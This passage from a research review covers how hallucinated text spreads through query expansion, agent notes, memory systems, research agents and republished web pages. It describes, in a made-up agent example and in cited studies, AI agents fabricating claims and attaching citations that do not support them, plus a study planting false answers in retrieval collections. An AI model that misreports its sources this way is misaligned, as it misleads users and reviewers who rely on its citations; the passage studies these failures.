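| FEVER, HyDE | 26.8 | 37.3 | 40.0 | 23.4 |
| SciFact, Query2doc | 51.2 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 45.9 |
| SciFact, HyDE | 55.1 | 61.2 | 68.4 | 50.8 |

Expansion scored well above the no-expansion baseline on matched claims and below it on unmatched claims. The pattern was the same on AVeriTeC, where the researchers measured how closely the retrieved text resembled the gold evidence. Yoon and colleagues conclude that expansion consistently improved results only when the passages contained sentences that the gold evidence entailed.

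The comparison has a serious weakness, because the baseline covers all claims, and unmatched claims may be harder to search for in any case. For Query2doc on FEVER, 75.8% of claims were matched. Suppose that without expansion the matched claims would have scored 35.1 and the unmatched ones 18.4:

0.758 × 35.1 + 0.242 × 18.4 ≈ 31.1

This is almost exactly the published baseline of 31.0, but in this case expansion would have added 5.4 points to both groups. The published figures therefore cannot show that expansion failed on unmatched claims.

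The results for other generators also include exceptions. With HyDE on FEVER, four of the seven models scored above the baseline even on unmatched claims. Llama 3.1 70B scored 30.4 on these claims, compared with 26.8 for Contriever alone. Yoon and colleagues also had HyDE write only one passage per claim, which removes any benefit from averaging.

A match is evidence that the model knew something relevant, but the researchers did not trace that knowledge to particular training documents. Such knowledge can help with everyday queries just as it does on the benchmark, so the benchmark scores are not necessarily misleading for those searches. The scores would be too optimistic for new or obscure subjects, which fact-checkers often have to research.

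An unmatched passage can also repeat the false claim that a fact-checker is testing. One such claim was that US deaths in 2020 were not materially different from those in the previous five years. The generated article also described mortality as steady, but the gold evidence showed far more deaths in 2020 than in any of those years. A search with that article could favour documents that support the false claim.

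### Unfamiliar queries

In *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) made a comparison missing from Yoon and colleagues' results. They divided questions by whether the generator could answer them, then measured retrieval for each group with and without expansion. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, they required the generator's answer to match a reference answer exactly. For MS MARCO and the biomedical questions of BioASQ, they used GPT-4 Turbo to judge the answers.

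The table shows how nDCG@10 changed when Llama 3 8B wrote a Query2doc passage. "Unknown" questions are those that Llama could not answer.

| Dataset | BM25, unknown | BM25, known | Contriever, unknown | Contriever, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | +7.4 | +9.4 | −2.3 | +2.5 |
| TriviaQA | +3.2 | +3.9 | −1.9 | +0.3 |
| MS MARCO | −1.1 | +4.0 | −14.1 | −8.2 |
| BioASQ | +1.6 | +1.1 | −10.0 | −1.9 |

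Known questions did better in seven of the eight comparisons. But BM25 still gained 7.4 points on the Natural Questions examples that Llama could not answer, so a generator can help a search without knowing the answer. Exact match is strict, though, and may have labeled some questions unknown when Llama did know the answer. Without expansion, the unknown questions were no harder to search for, with BM25 scoring 21.7 on them and 19.9 on the known ones.

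The results for Contriever do not fit well with the argument that turning a passage into a vector removes its false details. If that were true, a vector search should lose less than a keyword search when the generator lacks knowledge, but the losses were larger with Contriever on all four datasets. Contriever also started from a much higher score on the first three, which left less room for improvement. The test used one passage instead of HyDE's average of several, so averaging might still have helped.

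Abe and colleagues link part of the harm to names. They compared "what" and "who" questions in MS MARCO with "how" questions. When Llama lacked the knowledge, its passages did not improve BM25's results on "what" and "who" questions but still improved them on "how" questions. An answer to a "who" question usually contains a proper noun, which retrievers weight heavily, whereas instructions that answer a "how" question can contain small errors and still use the right vocabulary.

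A third method, GaQR, rewrites the query as a clearer question without trying to answer it. In this test, it never scored below the unexpanded query on either type of question. Its gains were smaller when the model knew the answer, but it gave the model less opportunity to invent a name.

### Ambiguous queries

An accurate passage can also harm a search if it covers the wrong meaning of the query. "Michael Jordan" may refer to the basketball player or to a computer scientist, and a passage about basketball will draw the search away from the scientist. Gao and colleagues assumed that queries were unambiguous when they designed HyDE's averaging step, and left ambiguous queries to later work.

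Abe and colleagues tested query expansion on AmbigDocs, a set of questions about names that several people or things share. For queries with four or more meanings, Contriever's first 100 results included 72.8% of the relevant documents without expansion and 47.3% with a Query2doc passage added. For queries with two or three meanings, adding the passage reduced the figure from 88.7% to 71.7%.

The passages tended to favour the most popular meaning of a query. When the researchers counted only documents about that meaning, expansion generally helped or did no harm, but it worked less well for rarer meanings. The effect depends on the kind of ambiguity. On AmbigQA, where many questions are ambiguous about dates or the type of answer, Query2doc passages still improved BM25's recall by 13.1 points for ambiguous questions, compared with 16.6 for clear ones.

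### Filtering the passages before the search

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *GOLFer*, tried to make small generators more useful by deleting suspect sentences before the search. Llama 3 8B writes five passages for each query, and the filter gives every sentence s a score:

score(s) = U(s) · C(s)

U(s) measures the generator's uncertainty while writing the sentence. For each word, the software multiplies the entropy of the model's predictions (how widely the model spreads probability over possible words) by the average attention weight the word receives from later words, so that uncertainty about influential words counts for more. It then averages these products over the sentence.

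C(s) measures disagreement with the other four passages. A natural language inference model compares the sentence with each of them, and

C(s) = average of e^c / (e^c + e^n)

where c is the model's raw score for contradiction and n its raw score for entailment. The software deletes a sentence if the product of U and C is above 0.8. Because the two factors multiply, a false sentence can survive if the generator writes it confidently or repeats it in the other passages.

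After filtering, a second component called the combiner adds the query. For dense retrieval, it gives 60% of the weight to the query's vector and divides the other 40% among the passages, giving more to those generated with more confidence. For BM25, it repeats the query 20 times.

Liu and Zhang tested the two components separately with a dense retriever called Aggretriever. The table gives nDCG@10.

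| Search text | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Query without expansion | 68.4 | 69.7 |
| Passages with the filter only | 68.6 | 64.6 |
| Passages with the combiner only | 72.1 | 71.9 |
| Passages with both | 73.0 | 72.2 |

Adding the filter to the combiner raised scores by 0.9 and 0.3 points, which are small differences for sets with only 43 and 54 judged queries. Without the combiner, the filtered passages did worse than the plain query in 2020. HyDE, using the same passages without a filter, scored 73.5 and 72.0 with this retriever, about the same as the full system. GOLFer had a clearer lead over Query2doc when both used BM25 (59.5 against 53.9 on the 2019 queries), but that comparison does not isolate the filter's contribution.

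Keeping the user's own words prominent helped the search more than deleting suspect sentences did. Wang and colleagues' results support this, since their passages helped BM25 only when combined with the query.

### Grounding the search text in the collection

GOLFer compares generated passages only with one another, while other methods take guidance from real documents. *Query Expansion by Prompting Large Language Models* (2023) includes a version that first searches with the original query and shows the generator the top three results before it writes. *Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval with Embeddings from Relevance Feedback* (2024) uses relevance feedback from a language model to avoid the problems of hypothetical documents.

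The system in *Automatic In-Domain Exemplar Construction and LLM-Based Refinement of Multi-LLM Expansions* (2026) puts four example queries in the prompt, each with a passage from the target collection. Two models write expansions, and a further step refines them into one. A generator can learn the collection's vocabulary from the examples, but they concern other queries, so they may not supply a fact it lacks.

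Jaiswal, Uprety and Tiwari (2026), in *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection*, instead check individual terms. Their method, SAFE-QE, retrieves documents with the original query and scores each term t that the generator proposes:

s(t) = γ(t) − λ · ρ(t) · (1 − γ(t)) + μ · freq(t)

Here γ measures how well the retrieved documents support the term, from 0 to 1, and freq is the share of the generator's samples that contain it. ρ measures how often the term still appears when the software drops and rearranges parts of the query. A term that keeps appearing without support in the documents probably reflects the model's general tendencies more than the user's query, so its score is reduced. The weights λ and μ are adjustable. SAFE-QE then removes terms with too little support and selects a small set that covers as many of the retrieved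 documents as possible.

The researchers counted the added terms that had no support in any document annotators judged relevant. Query2doc added an average of 27.8 such terms per query, and HyDE added 57.5. Two earlier methods that use retrieved text, CSQE and MILL, added 7.9 and 7.5. SAFE-QE added 4.3 according to the paper's text, but 4.8 according to its table.

Much of this reduction comes from adding less text. SAFE-QE added about 10 terms per query, compared with 43 for Query2doc and 87 for HyDE. The unsupported share fell less sharply, from about 66% for both of those methods to 47%. Unsupported text can also be true. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the generated passage on the death of Tsar Nicholas II correctly mentions a firing squad, but the phrase would count as unsupported if no document judged relevant contained it.

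Removing these terms hardly affected the rankings. On four collections combined, SAFE-QE scored 40.3 on nDCG@10, Query2doc 41.1 and HyDE 39.9. This is only weak evidence that most unsupported terms are harmless, because the original queries scored 41.0, so expansion itself had little effect. SAFE-QE was the slowest method, at 11 seconds per query compared with four for Query2doc.

Grounding also has a problem when the first search fails, which is when the query most needs expansion. If none of the retrieved documents mentions Benny Hammond, a filter that keeps only what those documents support will delete his name, even when the generator got it right.

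Expansion worsened the average results of SPLADE, a retriever that learns which words to weight and add. Across the six collections that Jaiswal and colleagues tested, its average nDCG@10 was 59.6 with the original queries, 53.5 with Query2doc and 53.7 with HyDE. SAFE-QE reduced the loss, but the average was still only 55.9.

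## Errors carried forward through notes, summaries and memory

When a system uses an invented passage only for search, the false details usually leave the input once the retriever returns real documents. An agent on a long task keeps much more of its own text. It writes a plan, notes on its findings and summaries of earlier steps, and keeps rereading them until the task ends.

Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agents that retrieve documents, describe this as a working memory M that grows with each step t. After a search, the software adds the retrieved text o_t. After a step of reasoning, it adds the model's own conclusion c_t:

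M_{t+1} = M_t ∪ {o_t} or M_{t+1} = M_t ∪ {c_t}

The agent chooses its next action by reading everything in M. The formula does not mark a conclusion as less reliable than a retrieved document, so a false conclusion can influence every later step, including what the agent searches for. However, each new document gives the agent another chance to notice the mistake.

### One invented claim in four steps

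Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, quote a conversation in which GPT-4 wrote that John P. Hale, a 19th-century senator from New Hampshire, had attended the University of Pennsylvania Law School. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 wrote that this university was not Hale's alma mater and correctly named Bowdoin College. In the made-up example below, a research agent makes the same mistake while preparing a short biography.

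| Step | What the agent writes | Link to a source |
|---|---|---|
| First note | "Bowdoin College, 1827 (biography page). Probably then Penn Law School (from memory)." | The note records that the second claim has no source |
| Search | A query for "John P. Hale Penn Law School", which returns a history of the school that does not mention Hale | The query repeats the claim without the doubt, but the note still exists |
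| Summary | "Hale attended Bowdoin and Penn Law School. Sources: biography page, history of the law school." | **Lost here:** the claim now looks as if it came from one of the two pages |
| Final report | "Hale studied law at the University of Pennsylvania", citing the history of the law school | A false link has replaced the missing one |

Until the third step, anyone with the first note could see that the law school came from the model's memory. The summary drops "probably" and "from memory". If the agent then deletes its earlier steps to save space, it cannot recover those qualifiers.

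The final report is faithful to the summary, so someone comparing the two would find no error. The agent's best chance to catch the mistake came in the second step, when the school's history didn't mention Hale, but a missing name is easier to overlook than a contradiction.

### Defending an early wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues' experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because it used ChatGPT and GPT-4 as they were in 2023. The researchers wanted questions that the models would answer before doing the necessary work. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

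- Is this number prime? All the numbers were primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the answer was always yes.
- Did any US senator represent a certain state and attend a certain college? The answer was always no.
- Does a series of flights connect two cities, given a list of 12 flights? The answer was always no.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 both began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT answered 60.1% of the questions wrongly and GPT-4 83.4%, and they gave a justification for every wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 stated that 9,677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685.

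Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model about the false claim in a new conversation, for instance whether 9,677 was divisible by 13. On average across the three sets, ChatGPT recognised 67.4% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87.0%. (ChatGPT's figure may be slightly too high, because its percentage for the senator questions doesn't match the count beside it.) The models therefore often supported an earlier answer with claims that they rejected when asked about them separately.

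The prime numbers are weaker evidence for this than the other two sets. A model with a habit of answering "No" would deny that the number was prime and then correctly deny that 13 was a factor. With the senators and flights, the wrong first answer was "Yes", so the same habit cannot explain those results.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question reduced the average error rate to 9.4% for ChatGPT and 3.9% for GPT-4. But 94.9% of GPT-4's remaining errors included a false claim that it could identify as false when checking it separately. In these cases, a mistake early in the reasoning led to others. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to association, in which a false premise or a repeated wrong answer makes the model more likely to continue with the false output.

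### How past errors affect later steps

Independent errors add up over the steps of a task as they do over the claims in a passage. If each step succeeds with probability p and the model corrects nothing, the number of steps it can complete with an overall success rate of s is

H_s = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693.

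Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether p itself falls when the context contains mistakes. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total:

S_t = S_{t−1} + D[k_t]

Here k_t is the word in turn t and D[k_t] is its number. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning. Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first test, made almost no mistakes on the first turn, but by turn 15 more than half of its runs contained an error.

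A long history can lower accuracy even if it contains no mistakes. To separate this effect from that of mistakes, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong totals. They counted the model's answer at turn 100 as correct if it updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

Accuracy fell as the share of wrong totals rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models handled long histories better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But even these models did worse when the history contained errors.

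Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which reason at length before they answer, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every previous answer was wrong. Prompting models not trained to reason this way to write out their reasoning did not prevent the effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing the task, may make it less likely to continue the pattern in its context. The software also removed the models' earlier reasoning from the history, which may have helped.

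This is encouraging for newer agents, most of which use thinking models, but Qwen3 was the only family of such models in the test. The task also made past answers easy to ignore, because the dictionary and all the earlier words stayed in the input. The thinking models did not refer back to their previous totals when they reasoned, whereas an agent that has kept only its own summary of a document has to rely on that summary.

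Asking Google's Gemma 3 models to check their earlier totals helped at first, but the checks filled their input sooner, after which accuracy fell sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from checking and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while doing it.

Keeping only the most recent turns in the input worked better because the model saw fewer of its mistakes. This simple form of history compression suits a running total because the next step needs only the latest total. In a research task, it could remove the document that would have exposed a false note.

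Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in records of agents that had failed at more realistic tasks. They estimated that about 20% of the failures resembled it on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, 33% on the simulated shopping site WebShop and 48% on the simulated household ALFWorld. These estimates are rough because the researchers searched written descriptions of the failures for repeated mistakes and could not rerun the same tasks with the mistakes removed.

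### Writing and reading stored memories

Some assistants have a memory system that picks out facts from a conversation and stores them for later sessions. A false answer can result from a writing error, when the system stores something false or fails to update a memory, or from a reading error, when the model misuses an accurate memory. Users can't tell from the final answer alone which error occurred.

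*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) separately scores how well memory systems extract memories, update them and answer questions. It uses long, generated conversations for 20 fictional users, with 14,948 annotated memories and 3,467 questions. In some conversations, the assistant mentions something false about the user, who does not confirm it. In one example, a user's friends are Linda and Joseph, but the assistant refers to "Linda and Mark", and the memory system stores Mark.

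The table gives results for four systems on the shorter set of conversations, which averages about 160,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per user.

| System | Required memories stored | Accuracy of all stored memories | Unconfirmed false statements stored | Updates made correctly | Questions answered falsely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 55.1% | 62.1% | 15.2% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 43.2% | 25.5% | 19.2% |
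| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 48.2% | 16.4% | 22.2% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 19.2% | 5.2% | 30.0% |

The fourth column is the most relevant to generated context because it covers statements that came from the assistant and, once stored, were treated as facts about the user. MemOS stored more than half of them. In a longer version of the test, which added unrelated conversations to reach about a million tokens per user, it stored 71%.

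A system that stores less can still produce more false answers. Memobase kept the fewest false statements, mainly because it kept little of anything, yet it led to the most false answers. MemOS had the lowest rate of false answers despite its many false memories, probably because it also stored more of the facts needed to answer the questions. Several of the researchers also worked on MemOS.

The accuracy scores include many memories that matched nothing on the annotated list. For MemOS, about 45,200 of 71,800 stored memories matched an entry, and these were 86% accurate on average. Given the overall score, the remaining 26,600 must have averaged about 14%. The system was therefore much better at recording facts that mattered than at leaving out unsupported ones. GPT-4o did the scoring, so some low scores may be mistakes.

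The systems rarely made a false update, but they missed between 37% and 94% of the necessary ones. In one case, a user's health had worsened to "Poor", but the stored memory still described it as "Good". An outdated memory may have been accurate when the system wrote it, so someone checking it against the original conversation would find support for it. Chen, Niu and colleagues attribute most missed updates to failures in extraction, since a system cannot update a memory it never stored.

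The researchers conclude that errors in writing memories carry through to the answers, because systems that stored and updated memories well also tended to answer well. GPT-4o wrote all the answers, so differences between reader models cannot explain this pattern. But the researchers did not also test GPT-4o with the correct memories, so their results cannot show how many false answers came from errors in writing the memories and how many came from errors in reading them.

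### Research agents

Research agents search the web many times and write a report with citations. The best system on *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for such agents, was OpenAI Deep Research, with a hallucination rate of 23%. That figure covers only unsupported answers and invalid citations, so the true rate is probably higher.

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) also examined the steps before the final report. They tested agents from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, xAI and Salesforce on 100 tasks. Software split each agent's visible work into planned actions and individual claims, then compared the claims with the documents the agent had retrieved.

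Between 9.8% and 15.1% of claims had no support in those documents, an error Zhan and colleagues call fabrication. In another 7.5% to 21.4%, a retrieved document supported the claim but the agent cited a different one. The invented claim about Hale would count as fabrication even though the report gives a citation for it, because no retrieved page supports it.

These are all writing errors. To measure reading errors, the researchers grouped related pieces of retrieved text and calculated how often an agent ignored relevant groups while using less relevant ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is best, scores ranged from 0.10 for Salesforce's agent to 0.48 for xAI's Grok. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) also lists this problem, as "observation neglect".

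In the five agents whose planning was visible, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions relied on earlier fabrications. This is much lower than the fabrication rates and suggests that most false claims did not redirect the research. However, the measure covers only actions, so it would count the search for Hale at Penn Law School but not the later summary that repeated the claim.

Other results suggest that early errors matter more than this figure implies. Zhan and colleagues traced false claims and actions back to earlier ones and found that more than 57% of the original errors by Google's and OpenAI's agents came in the first third of the work. For most agents, wrong answers to short-answer questions often followed a fabrication in an intermediate summary. The fabrications may not have caused the wrong answers, since difficult questions could produce both.

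The agents also made less use of documents they found later, even when these were more relevant. They ignored 83.6% of the small groups of highly relevant text and 74.4% of the large ones. A single accurate page found late in the search may therefore do little to correct an early false note.

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Zhan and colleagues chose 75 tasks on which two other agents had hallucinated most and altered the other 25 so that they had no answer. The software that checks claims was 95.2% accurate on FEVER, but only 87.3% accurate on a set of scientific claims. Its 12.7% error rate on the scientific claims is about the same as the fabrication rates it was used to measure.

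### Reports from other agents

In some systems, several agents divide the work and send one another reports. An agent that receives a report may never see the documents it was based on or the doubts the sender left out. Two agents that have read the same false note may also look like independent sources for its claim.

*SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 36 kinds of failure collected from 55 studies of agents, including hallucinated facts, outdated memories, missing information from another agent and the spread of an error from one step to the next. It gives no rates. One remedy it describes is to tag text that an agent wrote, so that later agents do not mistake it for something else. With such a tag, readers of the summary about Hale would have known that an agent wrote it, but not which of the two claims had a source. To show that, each claim has to keep its own reference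 as it passes from agent to agent.

### Training agents on invented search results

Developers can train an agent to search by letting it attempt many questions and rewarding correct answers. This requires a very large number of searches, which are expensive on a commercial search engine. In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the search results during training, and the agent used Google only when they tested it.

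The model that stands in for the search engine receives the agent's query, the original question and the correct answer, and writes five documents of about 30 words each. The prompt specifies whether they should be "useful" or "noisy". To teach the model the difference, the researchers trained it on real search results that another model had sorted by whether they contained enough information to answer the query. Because the correct answer is in the prompt, the useful documents are less likely to get it wrong than those from GenRead's generator, which has to produce the answer itself.

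The probability of noisy documents rises during training:

p_i = p_s + (p_e − p_s) · (b^(i/m) − 1) / (b − 1)

Here i is the current training step, m is the total number of steps, p_s and p_e are the probabilities at the start and end, and b is normally 4. If the probability rose from 0 to 50%, for example, it would be only about 17% halfway through. The agent can therefore learn the basic procedure before it has to deal with many poor results.

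Two features of the training limit the harm that invented documents can do. The reward depends on how many words the agent's answer shares with the correct one, so an agent that repeats a false document usually loses reward. The software also leaves the documents' words out of the training update, so the agent does not learn to write them. But a document counts as "noisy" if it lacks the necessary information, and many noisy documents may contain nothing false. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would learn from persuasive false results.

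When tested with Google, agents trained on invented search results did slightly better than agents trained on real ones. Sun and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on six models with 3 billion or 7 billion parameters, and the agents trained on invented results scored 0.5 to 3.6 points higher in exact match, averaged over seven benchmarks. The advantage depended on the quality of the model that invented the results. One 3-billion-parameter agent scored 32.8 after training with Google, and 30.5, 33.5 and 34.5 after training with models of 3 billion, 7 billion and 14 billion parameters that had been trained to stand in for Google.

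Fan and colleagues, who used ZeroSearch as a baseline for their own method, found a less consistent advantage. With the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, ZeroSearch outscored Search-R1, which was trained on real Wikipedia searches, by 41.5 to 37.1. With the base version, which is only pretrained, Search-R1 outscored ZeroSearch by 40.4 to 27.9.

In Fan and colleagues' own method, self-search reinforcement learning, the agent writes its search results without seeing the correct answer, so its hallucinations can enter the training material. Leaving these results out of the training update improved performance here too, although the agent had written them itself.

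Before this training, Fan and colleagues also let models answer their own queries for up to ten rounds. For the same amount of generated text, this solved fewer questions than making more separate attempts. Errors may have accumulated over the rounds. The result may also reflect the scoring, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any attempt succeeded, and longer attempts meant fewer of them.

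Smaller agents, like the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, improved when up to three real search results replaced their own. Average scores rose from 35.2 to 41.9 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 26.0 to 32.8 for a Qwen model of the same size. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average fell, but the effect depended on the questions. With one real result, its score fell from 48.0 to 39.4 on Natural Questions but rose from 35.2 to 39.8 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions combine facts from several pages. The model may already have known many of the single facts in Natural Questions, in which case real results would have added less and been more likely to distract it. Unfamiliar style alone does not easily explain the difference, since the real results came from the same source in both tests.

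An agent can also run a real search only when one seems necessary. Fan and colleagues always ran a real search for the first query, then ran one for a later query only if the model became more uncertain while writing it. This cut the number of searches by 20% to 42%. Compared with using real results throughout, the score rose from 40.2 to 41.7 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model but fell from 46.8 to 43.4 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Like GOLFer's filter, this rule can miss hallucinations that the model writes with confidence.

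## Generated text that is published and retrieved again

An agent's notes usually stop mattering when its task ends, but its final report may last much longer. If someone posts the report online or saves it in a company's document collection, a retriever can return it to other readers for years. In the earlier example, a research agent wrote that John P. Hale studied law at the University of Pennsylvania. The made-up steps below continue the story:

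1. Someone publishes the agent's report on a history website.
2. A search engine adds the page to its index.
3. Another user asks where Hale studied. The retriever returns the page, and the reader repeats the claim with a link to it.
4. A student turns that answer into an article and publishes it, so two pages now name the law school.

The answer in the third step would pass a citation check, because the linked page really does contain the claim.

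The student's article also makes the claim look better supported than it is. Suppose a yes-or-no claim is as likely to be true as false, and each source is right 80% of the time. One source in favour makes the odds 4 to 1. Three independent sources in favour make them 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. But if two of the three copied the other one, the odds are still 4 to 1, or 80%. Naphade's tests with paraphrases suggest that readers often treat copies as separate sources.

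This loop needs no retraining, unlike model collapse, in which models deteriorate after training on generated text.

### Hallucinations added to a large collection

Yikang Pan, Liangming Pan and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of the loop's first pass in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*. They paired 1,500 questions from Natural Questions with 21 million Wikipedia passages, and 1,534 questions about Covid-19 news with 3.3 million news passages. GPT-3.5 wrote a background document for each question from a prompt like GenRead's, and the researchers added these documents to the passage collections.

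Some documents contained false claims, although nobody had asked for them. One question was about the minimum effectiveness that the US health official Anthony Fauci hoped for in a Covid-19 vaccine in June 2020. The accepted answers are 70% and 70% to 75%, but the document stated that 50% would satisfy him.

For comparison, the researchers also planted deliberate falsehoods. GPT-3.5 either wrote an article supporting a given false answer or restated that answer in ten ways. DPR then retrieved 100 passages for a reader model trained on question answering, or ten when GPT-3.5 was the reader. The table gives exact match (EM) scores.

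| Text added to the collection | Natural Questions, trained reader | Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 | Covid-19 news, trained reader | Covid-19 news, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 37.1 | 23.6 | 20.5 |
| Ordinary generated documents | 47.4 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 16.8 |
| Articles supporting a false answer | 42.3 | 30.1 | 15.7 | 13.8 |
| False answer restated ten ways | 30.5 | 23.7 | 11.7 | 9.3 |

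The ordinary documents lowered scores by two to four points, a relative loss of 5% to 6% on Natural Questions and 15% to 18% on the news questions. Pan and colleagues suggest that the loss was larger on the news questions because GPT-3.5 knew less about the news and the news collection had fewer useful passages to counter the false ones. Giving the readers more passages hardly reduced the loss.

The generated text made up only about 0.02% of the Wikipedia collection and 0.1% of the news collection. These percentages make the result look more alarming than it is. GPT-3.5 wrote each document for one of the test questions, so DPR was very likely to retrieve it, whereas the average false page on the web matches far fewer questions.

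In GenRead, adding generated passages to retrieved ones improved the answers rather than causing a loss. The difference may be partly because GenRead's reader was trained on both kinds of passage, whereas the trained reader in this test learned from a clean collection.

### Whether retrievers rank generated text higher

A generated page can influence an answer only if the retriever returns it. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, were the first to report that many retrievers give such pages an advantage, which they called source bias. They had Llama 2 rewrite every document in SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, and NQ320K, a set of 109,739 Wikipedia documents from Natural Questions. Llama 2 did not see the queries. Human judges compared 100 pairs of documents and found the two versions equally relevant in all but one.

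The researchers then mixed the two versions and searched them together. In the simplest form of their measure, H is the percentage of queries for which a relevant human-written document came first, and G is the percentage for which a relevant generated document did. The score is

relative Δ = (H − G) / ((H + G) / 2) × 100%

The score runs from −200% to 200%, and a negative score means that the retriever favoured generated text. On NQ320K, Contriever put a relevant human document first for 25.9% of queries and a generated one first for 32.5%, a score of −22.6%. The other three dense retrievers also had negative scores, while BM25 scored +16.5%. On SciFact, a model that reorders BM25's results scored −67.3%.

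Scores that count only the top result overstate the practical effect. The two versions of a document are almost equally relevant, so a tiny difference decides which one ranks first, and the other may rank just below it. When Dai and colleagues counted the first five results, Contriever's score on NQ320K was only −6.5%.

All four of these dense retrievers had trained on MS MARCO. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl therefore used the same documents to test retrievers before and after several kinds of training. The table gives Contriever's relative Δ for the top result. (The paper's printed formula leaves out the division by two, but its figures include it.)

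| Contriever's training | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| No relevance labels | +19.9% | +17.7% |
| MS MARCO | −25.5% | −22.6% |
| Human-written passages from the same dataset | −16.5% | +96.4% |
| Llama 2's rewrites of those passages | −57.1% | −49.7% |

The score of +96.4% means that Contriever put the human version first for 41.7% of queries and the generated version first for 14.6%. After training on the rewrites, it put the generated version first for 36.7% and the human version first for 22.1%. The preference therefore depends on training and is not built into dense retrieval.

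Contriever was the most extreme case. On NQ320K, the other three retrievers scored between +33% and +46% after training on human-written passages, and between −6% and +16% after training on generated ones. Training on human-written passages did not reliably prevent the bias, as Contriever's SciFact result shows, although SciFact has far fewer training examples than NQ320K.

MS MARCO's passages are also human-written, so it is not obvious why training on them would make a retriever favour generated text. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that the passages annotators marked as relevant were more predictable to a language model than the rest of the collection, and used slightly rarer words. Generated passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. Their explanation is that a retriever that learns to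 use such features as a shortcut to relevance will also rank generated text higher. Five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured generated text on all 14 test collections, though some differences were not statistically significant. Results for retrievers trained without labels were mixed.

Predictability alone explains little of this. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) proposed that retrievers overrate predictable text, but Huang and colleagues found only a very weak correlation between predictability and the retrievers' scores (no stronger than −0.033). Xion and Nejdl measured predictability with Contriever's own encoder and found that, on SciFact, the more predictable version of a document scored higher in only 42.2% of pairs, less often than chance.

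*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found that keyword retrievers had no fixed preference between human-written and generated documents, but tended to favour generated ones when a model had rephrased the query. Expanding a query with a passage that a model invented might have the same effect.

Llama 2's rewrites kept the meaning of the originals, so none of this implies that retrievers favour false text; a false page gets the same advantage as a true one.

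### Ten rounds of publishing and retrieving

*Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) simulated the whole loop of generating, publishing and retrieving text, using 200 questions from each of four datasets, including Natural Questions and PopQA. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, each wrote a 100-word background document for every question from memory, and the researchers added these documents to the collection. In each later round, a retriever returned five documents and the models used them to write new ones. The software deleted phrases such as "As an AI language model" from the new documents, then added them to the collection too.

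When the collection held only five generated documents per question, they filled 72.8% of Contriever's first five results on Natural Questions and 34.1% of BM25's. After ten rounds, human-written text made up less than 10% of the first 50 results on every dataset. The experiment's design partly explains this, because by then the collection held about 50 generated documents per question and no new human-written ones.

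On Natural Questions, the share of questions with a right answer in the first five results fell by an average of 21.4% between the first and last rounds, but the models' own accuracy hardly changed.

A hypothetical example shows how both can happen. For 60 of 100 questions, three of the first five documents contain the right answer, and for the other 40, two do. The reader follows the majority, so it answers 60 questions correctly. Each round adds documents that repeat the majority answer, until all five contain the right answer for the 60 questions and none do for the other 40. Accuracy is still 60%, but the share of questions with at least one document containing the right answer has fallen from 100% to 60%.

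Chen and colleagues found nearly this pattern. By the tenth round, the documents retrieved for correctly answered questions almost always contained the right answer, and those for wrongly answered questions almost never did. Fewer than 1% of questions changed between right and wrong from one round to the next. The loop had not produced more wrong answers overall, but it had pushed the documents that could have corrected them down the search rankings.

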